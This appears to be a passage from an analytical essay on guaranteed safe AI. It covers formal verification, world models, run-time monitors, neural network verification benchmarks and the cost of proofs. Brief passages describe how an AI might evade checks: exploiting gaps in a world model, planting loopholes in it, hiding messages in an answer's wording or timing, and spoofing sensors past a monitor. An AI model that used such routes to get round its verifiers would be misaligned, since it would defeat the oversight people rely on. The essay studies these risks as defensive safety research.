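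The bound is a worst case because it treats every error in the model as if it led to harm. Most errors in a demand forecast are harmless, so the real risk is usually far lower. But the proof can't show which errors are harmless, and harmful ones become more likely when an attacker looks for places where the model is wrong. The same can happen without any ill intent when an AI system searches for the best plan the verifier will accept, since a plan can look excellent because the model has missed its drawbacks.

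### The critics' case

*Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) argues that guaranteed safe AI moves the problem from showing that the AI system is safe to showing that the world model matches the world closely enough. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the testing library Hypothesis, likes formal verification and wants it in the portfolio of safety research, but he thinks many papers claim too much for it. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing possible failures and asking directly why each would or wouldn't happen.

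Andrew Dickson raised more detailed objections, also in 2024, which Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) quotes and answers one by one. Dickson argues that a proof can only be about a simplified representation of the world, and that even a perfect set of rules would be useless without detailed data on the world's initial state. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that the lander's software was free of certain bugs, but they had no proof that the rover would land, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the software from running. He accepts that AI will help to find proofs, but doubts that it will help much with models until it is superintelligent, which he argues would be too late.

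Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model and gave three replies. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model gives a weak guarantee rather than a false one. This is a good answer where people know how uncertain they are, but the model's uncertainty won't account for errors nobody has thought of.

Their second reply is that the most worrying AI systems are those that could reliably carry out complicated plans, and that such a system could exist only if the world is predictable enough to model. But modelling the world well enough for a guarantee is harder, because the guarantee has to cover every plan, including those that rely on parts of the world nobody understands. An attacker needs only one plan that works, and can choose one that relies only on the predictable parts.

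The third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that building a world model at least means writing them down. That is true, and useful because other people can then find the mistakes. But writing an assumption down doesn't make it more accurate, and it can still be too wrong to support a figure such as one in a million.

Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, also narrows the claim. She considers the approach best suited to fields with a solid scientific understanding and without chaotic behaviour, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She doesn't think it is a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain. Hatfield-Dodds, in a comment on Ammann's reply, complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, and about AI in general when arguing that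 it is important, though he admits that these are often different advocates. Another commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work such domains cover. Ammann's reply doesn't include that figure, which would settle a good part of the dispute.

### Design the system so that it is easy to model

Steve Omohundro, who wrote one of the proposals with Tegmark, thinks the critics misunderstand the task. In a comment on Ammann's reply, he writes that engineers should design systems in which they can have high confidence, as they already do, rather than take a complicated system and prove it safe. Chip manufacturers, for instance, publish design rules, and a circuit that follows them will behave as the simple model of ones and zeros predicts, although the underlying physics is very complicated.

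Bridges are evidence that such models can work. According to figures cited by Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. That theory didn't have to model every atom in the steel. An AI system could translate such engineering rules into a formal language and prove that a new design follows them, and the proof would be useful because anyone could check it.

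But the rules for bridges were written for designers who want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to fall could probably follow every rule and exploit something the rules don't cover. The low failure rate comes from bridges that faced wind, rust and traffic, so it is weak evidence about designs by an untrusted AI. Formal rules are therefore more convincing as a check on honest engineers than as a defence against hostile ones, who are Omohundro's main worry.

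### Models that are rough but never wrong

Ammann's most important reply is that a guarantee can rest on an imprecise model as long as the model is sound, meaning that it never excludes anything that can really happen. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation. For example, a model that predicts a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is sound if the temperature does stay below 50, whether the true value is 20 or 45.

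When a self-driving car follows another car at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), its world model can allow the driver in front to brake at any moment, as hard as the tyres permit, say 8 metres per second squared. The world model then doesn't have to predict when that driver will brake, which would take a model of the driver's mind. The car in front needs at least 56 metres to stop. If the self-driving car takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it travels 15 metres before it brakes and 75 metres while braking. So it is safe if it stays at least 34 metres behind (15 + 75 − 56).

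This guarantee doesn't get weaker with each step, because "the gap is big enough to stop in" is an invariant. It holds after any number of steps, provided the world stays inside the limits of the model. In terms of the earlier bound, a set of possible behaviours replaces the single distribution Q. The verifier shows that harm has probability at most d for every behaviour in the set, and if the real world's behaviour is in the set, e disappears. This also answers much of Dickson's point about initial conditions, since the car needs only a few measurements with margins for error, not a complete description of the road.

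The more possibilities the model allows for, the more cautiously the car must drive, and a model that allowed for everything would keep it parked. If the model also allows for the car in front stopping instantly, because it might hit something, the safe gap grows from 34 to 90 metres. On a busy motorway other drivers would keep moving into that space. If the model allows for ice, where the self-driving car might brake at only 2 metres per second squared, the car would need 240 metres to stop.

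Hatfield-Dodds accepts the logic but doesn't believe anyone will find overapproximations that are both sound and useful for the problems that matter. His doubt seems too strong for following a car but reasonable for people's minds. Dalrymple and colleagues propose treating human behaviour like the driver's, as a set of things people might do, because a model of people that was both accurate and understandable would itself amount to a general AI. That works when the harm is a collision, because tyres limit what the driver can do. It is hard to find a similar limit when the harm is an AI system manipulating somebody.

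For that case, Ammann proposes restricting what the AI can communicate. If a verifier proves both that a solution is correct and that it is the only correct one, the AI can only choose whether to give it. This limits the AI to one bit of information, so it can't hide a message in how it words the solution. One commenter extended the idea to a rule that people are safe from any message shorter than N bits, but pointed out that nobody knows a good value for N and that the time an AI takes to answer could also carry information.

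### The same objections tested on DNA

Both sides use the example of machines that make DNA to order. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted these machines to run only with a proof of safety. The two sides disagree mostly about which statement to prove, and there are at least three candidates.

The most ambitious claim to prove is that a sequence is harmless to humans. Hatfield-Dodds calls this a request for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and he expects the proof would also need quantum chemistry. Dickson argues that the only way to predict how dangerous a new virus would be is to simulate a whole body. He is right that this is out of reach. In 2022, a leading simulation of a living cell covered 20 minutes of its life, and biologists had stripped that cell down to be as simple as possible.

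Ammann proposes a weaker statement, that a virus can't get into human cells. To check this, one would model whether any protein encoded by the virus's genes could interact with any protein on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus in. The model would cover a patch of cell membrane with a radius of about 100 nanometres. If no pair allows entry, the virus can't infect anyone. With 30 viral proteins and, say, 3,000 human ones, there would be 90,000 pairs to check, which is a lot of work but far less than simulating a body.

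This is an overapproximation, since many things that enter cells are harmless or helpful. Ammann acknowledges that it would rule out some gene therapies, and that the scheme is too hard for current capabilities. It would also miss a harmful sequence that somebody inserts with a gene-editing tool, because that sequence wouldn't need a protein to get it into cells. And the model of each pair has to be sound. If it misses one dangerous pair in 10,000, someone who can test dangerous designs against it will find one that passes after about 10,000 attempts.

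Omohundro's statement, that the machine makes only sequences on an approved list, is narrower still. He denies that he and Tegmark ever meant that a system would automatically judge which DNA is safe. A biosafety board would decide what goes on the list, and the proof would show that neither a person nor a powerful AI can make the machine produce anything else. This is mostly a claim about software and tamper-proof hardware, so it is by far the easiest of the three to prove. Still, the 2023 paper also described AI that would design biochemicals only if they were provably safe for humans, so the critics had some basis for the stronger reading.

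The list leaves the biology to the board instead of the proof. That is sensible because the board can refuse any sequence it doesn't understand, although this delays research on new sequences. The board would also have to consider what people can do with approved sequences afterwards. Someone might join two harmless fragments in a laboratory to make a dangerous one, which the proof about the machine would not rule out.

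Dickson's last objection applies to all three statements. A buyer or regulator can check the proof, but can't easily check that the machine in front of them is the one it describes, with no hidden changes to its circuits. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular device, together with tamper-resistant hardware. Her programme thesis of May 2026 still lists this as an open problem.

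### What AI can contribute to the models

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would give if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are hidden in the AI system's training data and design |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can read |
| 2 | A trained system that generates readable models of cause and effect, which people test against known science |
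| 3 | Readable models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None needed, because the requirement holds in every possible world |

A single system can use models of different levels, such as a strong model of its own sensors and a weaker one of the people around it. Engineers have long written good models of aircraft and some self-driving cars by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues think handwritten models of an economy or an ecosystem may never be accurate enough, so AI would have to help.

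The most practical suggestion from Dalrymple and colleagues is to have language models write the world model as a probabilistic program, which is ordinary code that includes random choices. For the grid, a few lines might set tomorrow's demand to a base level, add an amount for each degree below 15, and add a random error whose size comes from past data. An engineer can read those lines and notice, for example, that the program has no rule for public holidays. A trained simulator might make the same mistake, and nobody could find it by reading the simulator. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, the main difficulty is making such programs predict accurately.

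Another method is to learn the model from data, but learned models are often confidently wrong in situations they haven't met. In theory, the remedy is to keep many candidate models and weight each by how well it fits the evidence. Suppose two models of the grid fit a mild year equally well but disagree about heatwaves, and engineers' other knowledge gives the first a weight of 99% and the second 1%. If the probability of harm is one in a million in the first and 10% in the second, the weighted average is about one in 1,000. This guarantee is much weaker than one in a million, but it accounts for the chance that the second model is right. Calculating the weights exactly takes far too much computation, so researchers train neural networks to approximate them. The method also doesn't help if the true explanation isn't among the candidates.

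The most convincing AI-built models so far describe machines, such as the model that Google DeepMind's agents wrote for the proof about Signal's code. Testing can quickly expose mistakes in these models, and that probably matters more than how capable the agents are. Without enough testing, even these models go wrong, as one reportedly did in Cryspen's library.

The evidence is weaker for the physical world. Ammann's reply cites WorldCoder, in which a language model writes a program that describes its surroundings, as a sign that AI is gaining the ability to build such models, but gives no error rate. It also cites Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which trained entirely in a simulation fitted to data. The team used three extra springs to represent the hardest thing to simulate, the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. Ammann judges this good enough for the robot to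 beat most people.

The robot shows that a crude model can be good enough for a particular task. But as Ammann acknowledges, the springs are fitted to data and have no certified limit on their error. An error in table tennis only loses a point, so a robot whose model is wrong once in a hundred strokes would still be a strong player. At the same error rate, the bound for the grid system would pass 60% within 100 decisions.

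Ammann doesn't want AI to do all the modelling, because a mistaken or deceptive AI could write its own loophole into the world model. She wants narrow AI assistants that suggest parts of a model, propose edits, and point out surprising consequences of what the experts have written. AI could also search the scientific literature for hypotheses. The experts would still have to read and audit the result, and the effort of reading already matters for proofs about code. Dickson's distinction between finding proofs and building models has held up well so far, since the most impressive results of 2026 were in mathematics and software, where a wrong step shows up at once.

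### ARIA's common language for models

One difficulty is that scientists write different kinds of model in different formal languages. In a power grid, for example, differential equations describe the flow of power, which changes continuously. A circuit breaker is either open or closed, which suits a model with separate states. Modelling the weather requires probabilities, and the control system may contain a neural network. A single guarantee for the whole grid has to combine all of these models.

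ARIA's programme is trying to build a common foundation in which people can express each of these languages and connect them. It would have precise rules for joining models, so that a proof about a substation and a proof about a power line could combine into a proof about both. The approach is based on category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together, and it treats circuits, networks and programs as diagrams. Ammann compares the most ambitious version to the relational model that Edgar Codd proposed for databases in 1970, which became the basis for the standard way of storing and querying data. AI agents would be the main users of the new foundation.

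The language also has to express two kinds of uncertainty. Bayesian uncertainty comes with a probability, such as a 2% chance of a storm tomorrow, based on records. Knightian uncertainty covers events to which nobody can honestly assign a probability, such as a saboteur attacking a particular substation or customers all buying a new kind of heater. A language that allowed only probabilities would force people to invent them for these events. Instead, the model gives a range of possibilities, and the proof has to hold across the whole range, as with the braking driver.

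The programme, due to end in late 2027, plans to deliver a reference definition of the language, with exact meanings and a format that lets people track versions and changes. If it succeeds, uncertain models will be much easier to write, join and check. The numbers in those models will still have to come from measurement. For example, somebody must measure a transformer's failure rate before the language can record that it lies between one and five per cent a year.

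Ammann suggests that for climate, epidemics, ecosystems and whole economies, where the evidence is mixed and the causes are uncertain, verification may have to check only that a model is consistent, not that it is correct. In an epidemic model, for example, one part might assume that patients recover after five days on average and another after ten. Or people might leave the hospital part of the model and never reappear in the population. A machine can find contradictions like these, which people easily miss in a model with thousands of equations.

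A consistent model can still be false. If every part of the epidemic model uses the same wrong contact rate, the parts agree but the forecast is wrong. Checking for consistency gives no figure for e, so it can't support a bound on the probability of harm, and Ammann doesn't claim that it can. The aim in these fields is to make models clearer and more useful for human decisions, not to certify an AI system that acts by itself.

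### Can monitoring make up for a poor model?

A guarantee holds only while the world fits the model's assumptions, and a system can check this while it runs. A run-time monitor compares sensor readings with the model's predictions. If they differ too much, it hands control to a simpler backup. In the car example, the monitor might detect that the wheels are slipping more than the model assumes, and the backup would slow down and leave a larger gap.

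Ammann's reply describes the black-box simplex architecture, in which a verifier only has to show, a couple of steps ahead, that a backup controller could still bring the system to safety. If the next steps would lead to a state from which the backup couldn't recover, the backup takes over. This avoids having to prove that the advanced AI controller is safe over a long period, and short predictions are much easier to get right than long ones.

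The value of a monitor can be put into the earlier bound. If it catches a share q of the model's errors in time to prevent harm, the error term becomes roughly

nε × (1 − q)

A monitor that catches 99% of errors reduces the chance of an uncaught error as much as making the model 100 times more accurate. With 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in 10,000 per step, it cuts that chance from 10% to 0.1%. To match the proof's one in a million, the monitor would have to miss no more than one error in 100,000. Establishing that also takes a great deal of testing, although testers can speed it up by creating errors on purpose, which they can't do with the weather.

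A very sensitive monitor also raises false alarms. If it wrongly rejects one step in 1,000, the grid system would switch to its backup about 105 times a year. Operators who find that too disruptive will be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive.

The backup also needs a guarantee, and its proof should rest on a more cautious model. The monitor steps in because the original model has failed, so a proof based on that same model gives very little assurance that the backup is safe. For example, when a car detects ice, the proof for its backup should assume worst-case braking.

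Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but says it would be pointless if its advocates really believed they had a guarantee. This is a little unfair, since the guarantee always depended on the model being accurate, and the monitor checks that. He does have a point, because if the model is wrong once in 10,000 steps, the monitor and the backup provide most of the protection in the example and the proof adds only a little.

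A monitor therefore works best where errors show up in the sensors before they do damage and where there is a safe state to return to. For example, a car can slow down, and a grid can go back to its human operators. But an attacker who controls the sensors can keep the readings within the model's limits while something else happens. An error by a DNA machine would come to light only when people fell ill, and no backup could then undo the delivery.

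## Does cheaper proving help to verify the AI models themselves?

The guarantee for the self-driving car in the last section depends on a model of the road and on what the car's controller does. If the controller is a neural network, the guarantee requires a proof about the network. Cheap proof search helps less here than with ordinary software, because often the only proof anyone knows how to write is too long to check, and for the most capable models there may be no formal statement to prove.

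A neural network does a long series of simple calculations. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of learned weights, adds constants, and passes each result through a simple function, most commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. Proving that a program does this arithmetic correctly is ordinary software verification, and AI should make it cheaper. But a network can do its arithmetic correctly and still give bad answers.

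seL4's programmers gave each function a purpose, so they could say what it should do and what must stay true while it runs. Nobody chose a network's weights one by one. Training set them, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Nor does anyone have a formal statement of "behaves well" for a chatbot, for the reasons that made "does no harm" so hard to specify. Researchers therefore prove narrower things. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) deliberately calls them "properties" instead of "specifications".

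### How a bound passes through a network

The most common property that verifiers check is local robustness, meaning that small changes to a given input don't change the network's answer. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255. If each number may go up or down by 1, there are up to 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶, versions of the image. Nobody can test them all, so a verifier passes the whole set through the network at once, layer by layer.

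For example, a tiny network might take an input x between −1 and 1, compute ReLU(x) in one neuron and ReLU(−x) in another, and output their sum. The simplest method keeps a range for each number. Both neurons lie between 0 and 1, so the method gives an output range of 0 to 2. That range is correct but loose, because at most one neuron is nonzero for any x, so the output never exceeds 1.

If every layer doubled the range in this way, the bound would be about 1,000 times too wide after ten layers. Verifiers can limit this widening in two ways.

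The first is linear bound propagation, which keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never more than (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is never more than (1 − x)/2. These limits sum to 1 because the x terms cancel.

The second is to split the problem into cases. If x is at least 0, the second neuron is 0 and the output is x. If x is negative, the first neuron is 0. Each case is exact, but a network with 300 undecided neurons could need 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Good verifiers split only where the linear limits are too loose, but larger networks still have more undecided neurons and more layers in which the slack can grow. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify because they multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and linear limits fit products badly.

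### The largest networks anyone has verified

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the field's annual contest. The organisers ran 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. A tool settles a problem by proving that the network has the required property or by finding an input that violates it.

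| Networks | Parameters (learned numbers) in each | Problems that the winning tool settled |
|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16, which labels photographs | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 networks, which label small images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

VGGNet16 is the largest network whose size the organisers list. Kimi K2, an open-weight language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many. The vision transformers are closer to Kimi K2 in design, but it is more than 13 million times their size. The properties are modest too. For the vision transformers, each property is that the label stays the same if no colour value changes by more than 1/255 of its range.

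Training can make a network easier to verify but less accurate. One network in the competition correctly labels 83.5% of a set of test images, and the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved that 66.0% keep the right label when each colour value changes by up to 2/255. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

A problem set called safeNLP comes closest to the behaviour of a chatbot. Its small networks must recognise, for instance, when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A large language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The benchmark's designers draw a box around the numbers for several paraphrases of one sentence, and the property to be proved is that the small network classifies every point in the box correctly. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 cases, and the property failed in 662 of them. The points where it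 fails may not correspond to any real sentence, and nobody has verified the language model that produces the numbers.

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues claim the first end-to-end certificates for GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter language model from 2019. The certificates cover only tiny changes to the numbers that represent each token. By their own calibration, these changes are 3–7% of the smallest change that swapping one token for another would make, so the guarantee doesn't cover any rewording of a sentence. It also isn't fully proven, because it relies on an error term that they estimated from samples and doubled for safety, although they found no counterexample in 450 attempts on GPT-2 and a smaller model.

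AI has already greatly reduced the work of building verifiers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built a tool called Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, running mostly Claude Opus 4.8. Vibecheck came second in the competition, which Bak helps organise, settling 3,108 problems to α,β-CROWN's 3,164. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from it, but it settled only 111 of the 200 transformer problems. AI nearly matched years of expert work on these tools, but it did not overcome the limit on the size of model they can verify.

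The competition also shows where a kernel would help. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proving all 200 transformer properties, but it made ten errors on other problems and didn't have to supply a checkable proof. Ladner and colleagues want to require such proofs in the long term. They also point out that most verifiers model exact arithmetic while computers round, so the two can disagree when an input is very close to the boundary. Software verifiers can model the rounded arithmetic directly, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests them only on networks of up to 170,000 parameters.

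### Can understanding a network shorten the proof?

Local robustness doesn't cover inputs far from the chosen ones. The obvious way to prove a bound on a network's accuracy over all inputs is to run it on every one. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) showed that a proof can be much shorter if people first work out from the weights how the network does its job, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability.

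They trained tiny transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million. On inspection, each network turned out to do two things:

- It pays more attention to larger numbers. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it.
- It copies the numbers it attends to into its answer, in proportion to the attention.

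Given 3, 17, 9 and 12, for example, the 17 gets nearly 500 times as much attention as the 12, so the answer is 17. The hard inputs are those where other numbers are close to the largest. Given 17, 16, 16 and 16, the 17 gets only about 53% of the attention.

This explanation lets the proof skip most inputs. The order of the numbers hardly matters, so it's enough to check sequences made of the largest number, the last number and at most one other, with a margin for whatever the explanation leaves out. If the network gets those right, it gets the mixtures of them right too. Using more of the explanation shortens the proof further, but the guarantee weakens:

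| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences of at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantee weakens because the proof must assume the worst case for everything the explanation doesn't cover. Gross and colleagues call these leftovers "structureless" errors. Each may be small in practice, but when nobody knows how they combine, the proof must assume that they all push the answer the wrong way. The worst case grows from one component to the next, as the ranges did in the layer-by-layer method. Gross and colleagues studied one layer of a toy network, and they identify this compounding as a key obstacle.

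Better proof search could help with part of this. A better way of bounding the leftovers raised the figure for one of the shortest proofs from 34.9% to 70.2% at about the same length. An AI prover could look for more improvements of that kind, and it could also propose the explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to assess any explanation of a network's mechanism, whatever its source. A wrong explanation gives a weak bound, so an AI system could guess freely and learn from the bounds it gets, much as AlphaProof learned from whether Lean accepted its proofs.

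It is less clear whether language models have explanations good enough to use. Researchers usually replace part of such a model with a stand-in whose components, called features, have readable meanings. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tests these stand-ins for five families of small language models. In its example, slightly rewording a sentence about growing a pathogen culture makes the stand-in's main features describe workplace culture instead. Ladner and Althoff also used verifiers to bound the gap between stand-in and model, and on GPT-2 the bound grew in later layers. This wasn't only a weakness of the verifier, because their attacks also found larger real errors there.

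Using the verifier's bounds while training a stand-in cut the certified error by about 90% in one layer of GPT-2. Still, only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably survived rewording. This may be partly because GPT-2 itself is sensitive to wording: replacing one word with a synonym changed its prediction of the next word 21% of the time. All these bounds cover one layer at a time because the verifiers don't yet scale to the whole model.

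### Certificates for controllers

When a network controls a machine, one can often prove safety by finding a function that certifies it and checking a single step, instead of following the machine's whole future. The best-known such function is a Lyapunov function, which measures how far the system is from where it should be and must decrease at every step.

Suppose a network controls a room's heating and cooling. Let x be the room's temperature minus its target, in degrees, and let the network's output u be the change it makes in the next minute, so that the new difference is x + u. Take V(x) = x² as the Lyapunov function. A verifier proves that u lies between −0.3x and −0.7x for every x between −10 and 10. The new difference therefore lies between 0.3x and 0.7x, so V falls to at most 49% of its previous value each minute and is below 0.1% of its starting value after ten minutes. The bound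 on a single step thus shows that a room starting within 10 degrees of its target never moves further from it and converges to it.

Nobody can write down V directly for a drone, so researchers train a second network to serve as V. A verifier then searches for a state in which V does not decrease. If it finds one, training continues with that state included. If it proves that no such state exists, the certificate is valid however the network was trained. A barrier certificate works similarly, but it only has to show that the system never crosses from safe states into dangerous ones. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives an exact condition for ReLU networks, so a check can confirm a certificate or find a real flaw.

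The networks involved are small. In the 2026 competition, one set of certificates used networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters for systems described by two to six numbers. The best tools settled all 12 cases, and half of the certificates were invalid. Another set checked a Lyapunov function with six inputs and 275 parameters for a simplified quadrotor drone, and two tools settled all 80 problems. That set modelled the drone's physics with a small network trained to imitate the real equations, so the proof does not cover errors in the imitation, just as it would not cover any other error in a world model.

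The number of inputs matters more than the number of parameters here. If a verifier divided each input into 100 intervals, two inputs would give 10,000 boxes to check and six would give a trillion. Real verifiers divide only where they need to, but the number of boxes still grows steeply, and a model that takes camera images has thousands of inputs.

AI is suited to finding certificates for the same reason it is suited to finding proofs. *BarrierBench* (2025) tests language models on safety problems of this kind. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), language models write the certificates and an automatic solver or Lean checks them.

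### What better proof search could close

For neural network controllers with a few inputs, the remaining work is mostly search and engineering, and AI can do both. It can propose certificates, build faster verifiers, and prove that the verifiers and the software running the network are correct.

For large models, the main obstacle is the length of the proof. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, so no proof can go through them one by one. A shorter proof needs an explanation of how the model works, and nobody knows whether models of that size have explanations that are both short and accurate. AI may find such explanations, since compact proofs offer a way to score them. If a model's behaviour has no simple structure, even a better prover would not find a shorter proof.

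Missing specifications would still be a problem even if networks were as easy to verify as ordinary code. Aircraft collision avoidance has precise rules, and the tools settled every ACAS Xu problem. For a general-purpose assistant, a verifier could at best prove isolated properties, such as that the assistant always admits to being a machine when asked, and only after someone had defined what counts as asking.

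Cheap proofs are therefore more useful for containing a large model than for verifying the model itself. An AI agent could run inside a verified boundary like the one that contained the attackers in the HACMS tests, with a proof that the agent can't reach certain files or machines. But the boundary has to let the agent's answers through, so it doesn't protect against harmful ones.

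## Is verification getting cheaper fast enough to keep up?

Cheap proofs help most with ordinary software, but AI is also writing more of it every month. If the cost of verifying a line of code falls more slowly than the number of lines grows, the verified share of new software will shrink unless somebody spends much more on proofs.

### How fast is AI-written code growing?

Reports from Google and Microsoft, cited by de Moura, put the share of their new code written by AI at 25–30%. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds AI use in 17% of the most recent changes to open-source AI projects on GitHub, although its methods can only detect use that leaves a trace.

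These shares don't measure how much code there is. If AI writes 80% of it and people write as much as before, the total has grown fivefold, but if AI has only taken over work that people used to do, the total hasn't grown.

The most detailed measurement comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at one mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the pull requests each engineer merged per month. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it is merged. The firm reached the target ten months later. By then, about 90% of pull requests were AI-written, and the total was 3.1 times what it had been in early 2025. Pull requests without AI had therefore fallen to about a third of their earlier number, so AI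 had replaced some human work and added much more.

The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. Multiplying the two increases gives about 5.4 times as many changed lines in 13 months, or roughly 4.5 times a year. This estimate is rough because a median doesn't reflect the size of the largest changes. It is probably high for the industry, because the firm put no limit on its developers' use of AI tools. Changed lines are a better measure here than the size of the codebase, because any change can break a proof. The codebase grew much less, from about 4 million lines to 6.5 million in two years.

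AI's abilities have grown faster than its output of code. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, or grown about 17-fold a year. Later estimates, including one from the UK AI Security Institute, put the doubling time closer to four months, or eightfold growth a year. The figures for the newest models are uncertain. METR corrected its method in March, which cut some recent values by up to 20%, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The best models had reached 16 hours by the spring.

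Even at the slower rate, the length of the tasks models can do grew about tenfold in the 13 months in which the firm's pull requests tripled. Somebody still has to decide what to build, so a model that can do tasks ten times as long doesn't produce ten times as much code.

### Who checks the code now?

Human reviewers haven't kept up with the growth in code. At the firm that He et al. studied, the number of reviewers grew by half while pull requests tripled, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%. Because the total tripled, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

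The firm saw no obvious drop in code quality. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But neither measure would reveal a security hole that nobody has noticed yet.

Open-source projects show a similar trend. *Comprehension Audits* tracks pull requests from "fleet operators", who appear to be contributors running many agents at once. About half had a human review in early 2024, but the share later fell below 30%. AI-written changes in general were also less likely to be reviewed, but that gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a few very busy accounts may explain it.

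AI reviewers don't seem to take much pressure off people. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who had adopted AI review had as much difficulty keeping up as those who hadn't. The software company StrongDM has given up on human review altogether and tells its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

Kleppmann hoped that proofs would let people skip reviewing AI-generated code. Many people already skip the review without proofs, which costs nothing up front, so the market for verification is smaller than you would expect from the growth in code.

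### How fast are proofs getting cheaper?

Kleppmann calculates that seL4 took half a person-day of proof work per line of code. In April 2026 the average developer at one firm made 44 pull requests, or about 2,700 changed lines if each was of median size. At seL4's rate, verifying one developer's monthly output would take more than 60 specialists a month.

Agents verified cryptographic code in 2026 for a few dollars a line. At $3 a line, verifying one month of a developer's output would cost about $8,100. That is nine or ten times the $856 per developer that the firm spent that month on Claude Code, the main AI tool that helped write the code. Another tenfold fall in the price of verification would make the two roughly equal. The real cost would be higher, though, because the firm sells customer-support software, and no published standard defines what "correct" means for most of it.

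Nobody seems to have published a yearly series of cost per verified line for the same kind of code and with the same costs included. In the best available comparison, the cost per line fell about a hundredfold between seL4 in 2009 and the cryptographic code in 2026. That averages 1.3-fold a year over 17 years, but hardly any of the fall can have come before AI could write long proofs. If it all came in the last two years, the rate was tenfold a year. Part of the fall comes from the 2026 figure covering easier code and leaving out people's time.

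Benchmark scores are rising quickly too. Ammann cites the 2025 vericoding benchmark in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), a letter inviting funding applications. General-purpose models produced verified code for 82% of its tasks in one language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. A year later the Aria prover proved every lemma in the core of Iris, which is much harder, although people had already written the lemmas.

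Proofs have also become much longer. The seL4 team was maintaining about 600,000 lines of proof in 2017, and Claude wrote 300 times as many, 180 million, for the open-source libraries in 2026. Length is a poor measure of how much software is safe, though, because Claude's proofs cover only 239 entry points.

### A simple model of the verified share

Suppose the world spends B a year on verification, each verified line costs C, and people and AI produce N new lines. The money buys B/C verified lines, so the verified share of new code is

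B / (C × N)

Let B grow by a factor b each year, C fall by a factor c, and N grow by a factor g. The share then changes each year by a factor of

b × c / g

With b = 2, c = 10 and g = 5, the share quadruples every year. Suppose 0.01% of new code is verified now, which is a guess because nobody counts it. If the rates hold, the share would reach 1% in about 3.3 years and 100% about 3.3 years after that.

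| Spending (b) | Cost (c) | New code (g) | Yearly change in share | Time from 0.01% to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 5 | × 4 | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | × 2 | 6.6 years |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | × 1.2 | 25 years |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | × 0.8 | Never |
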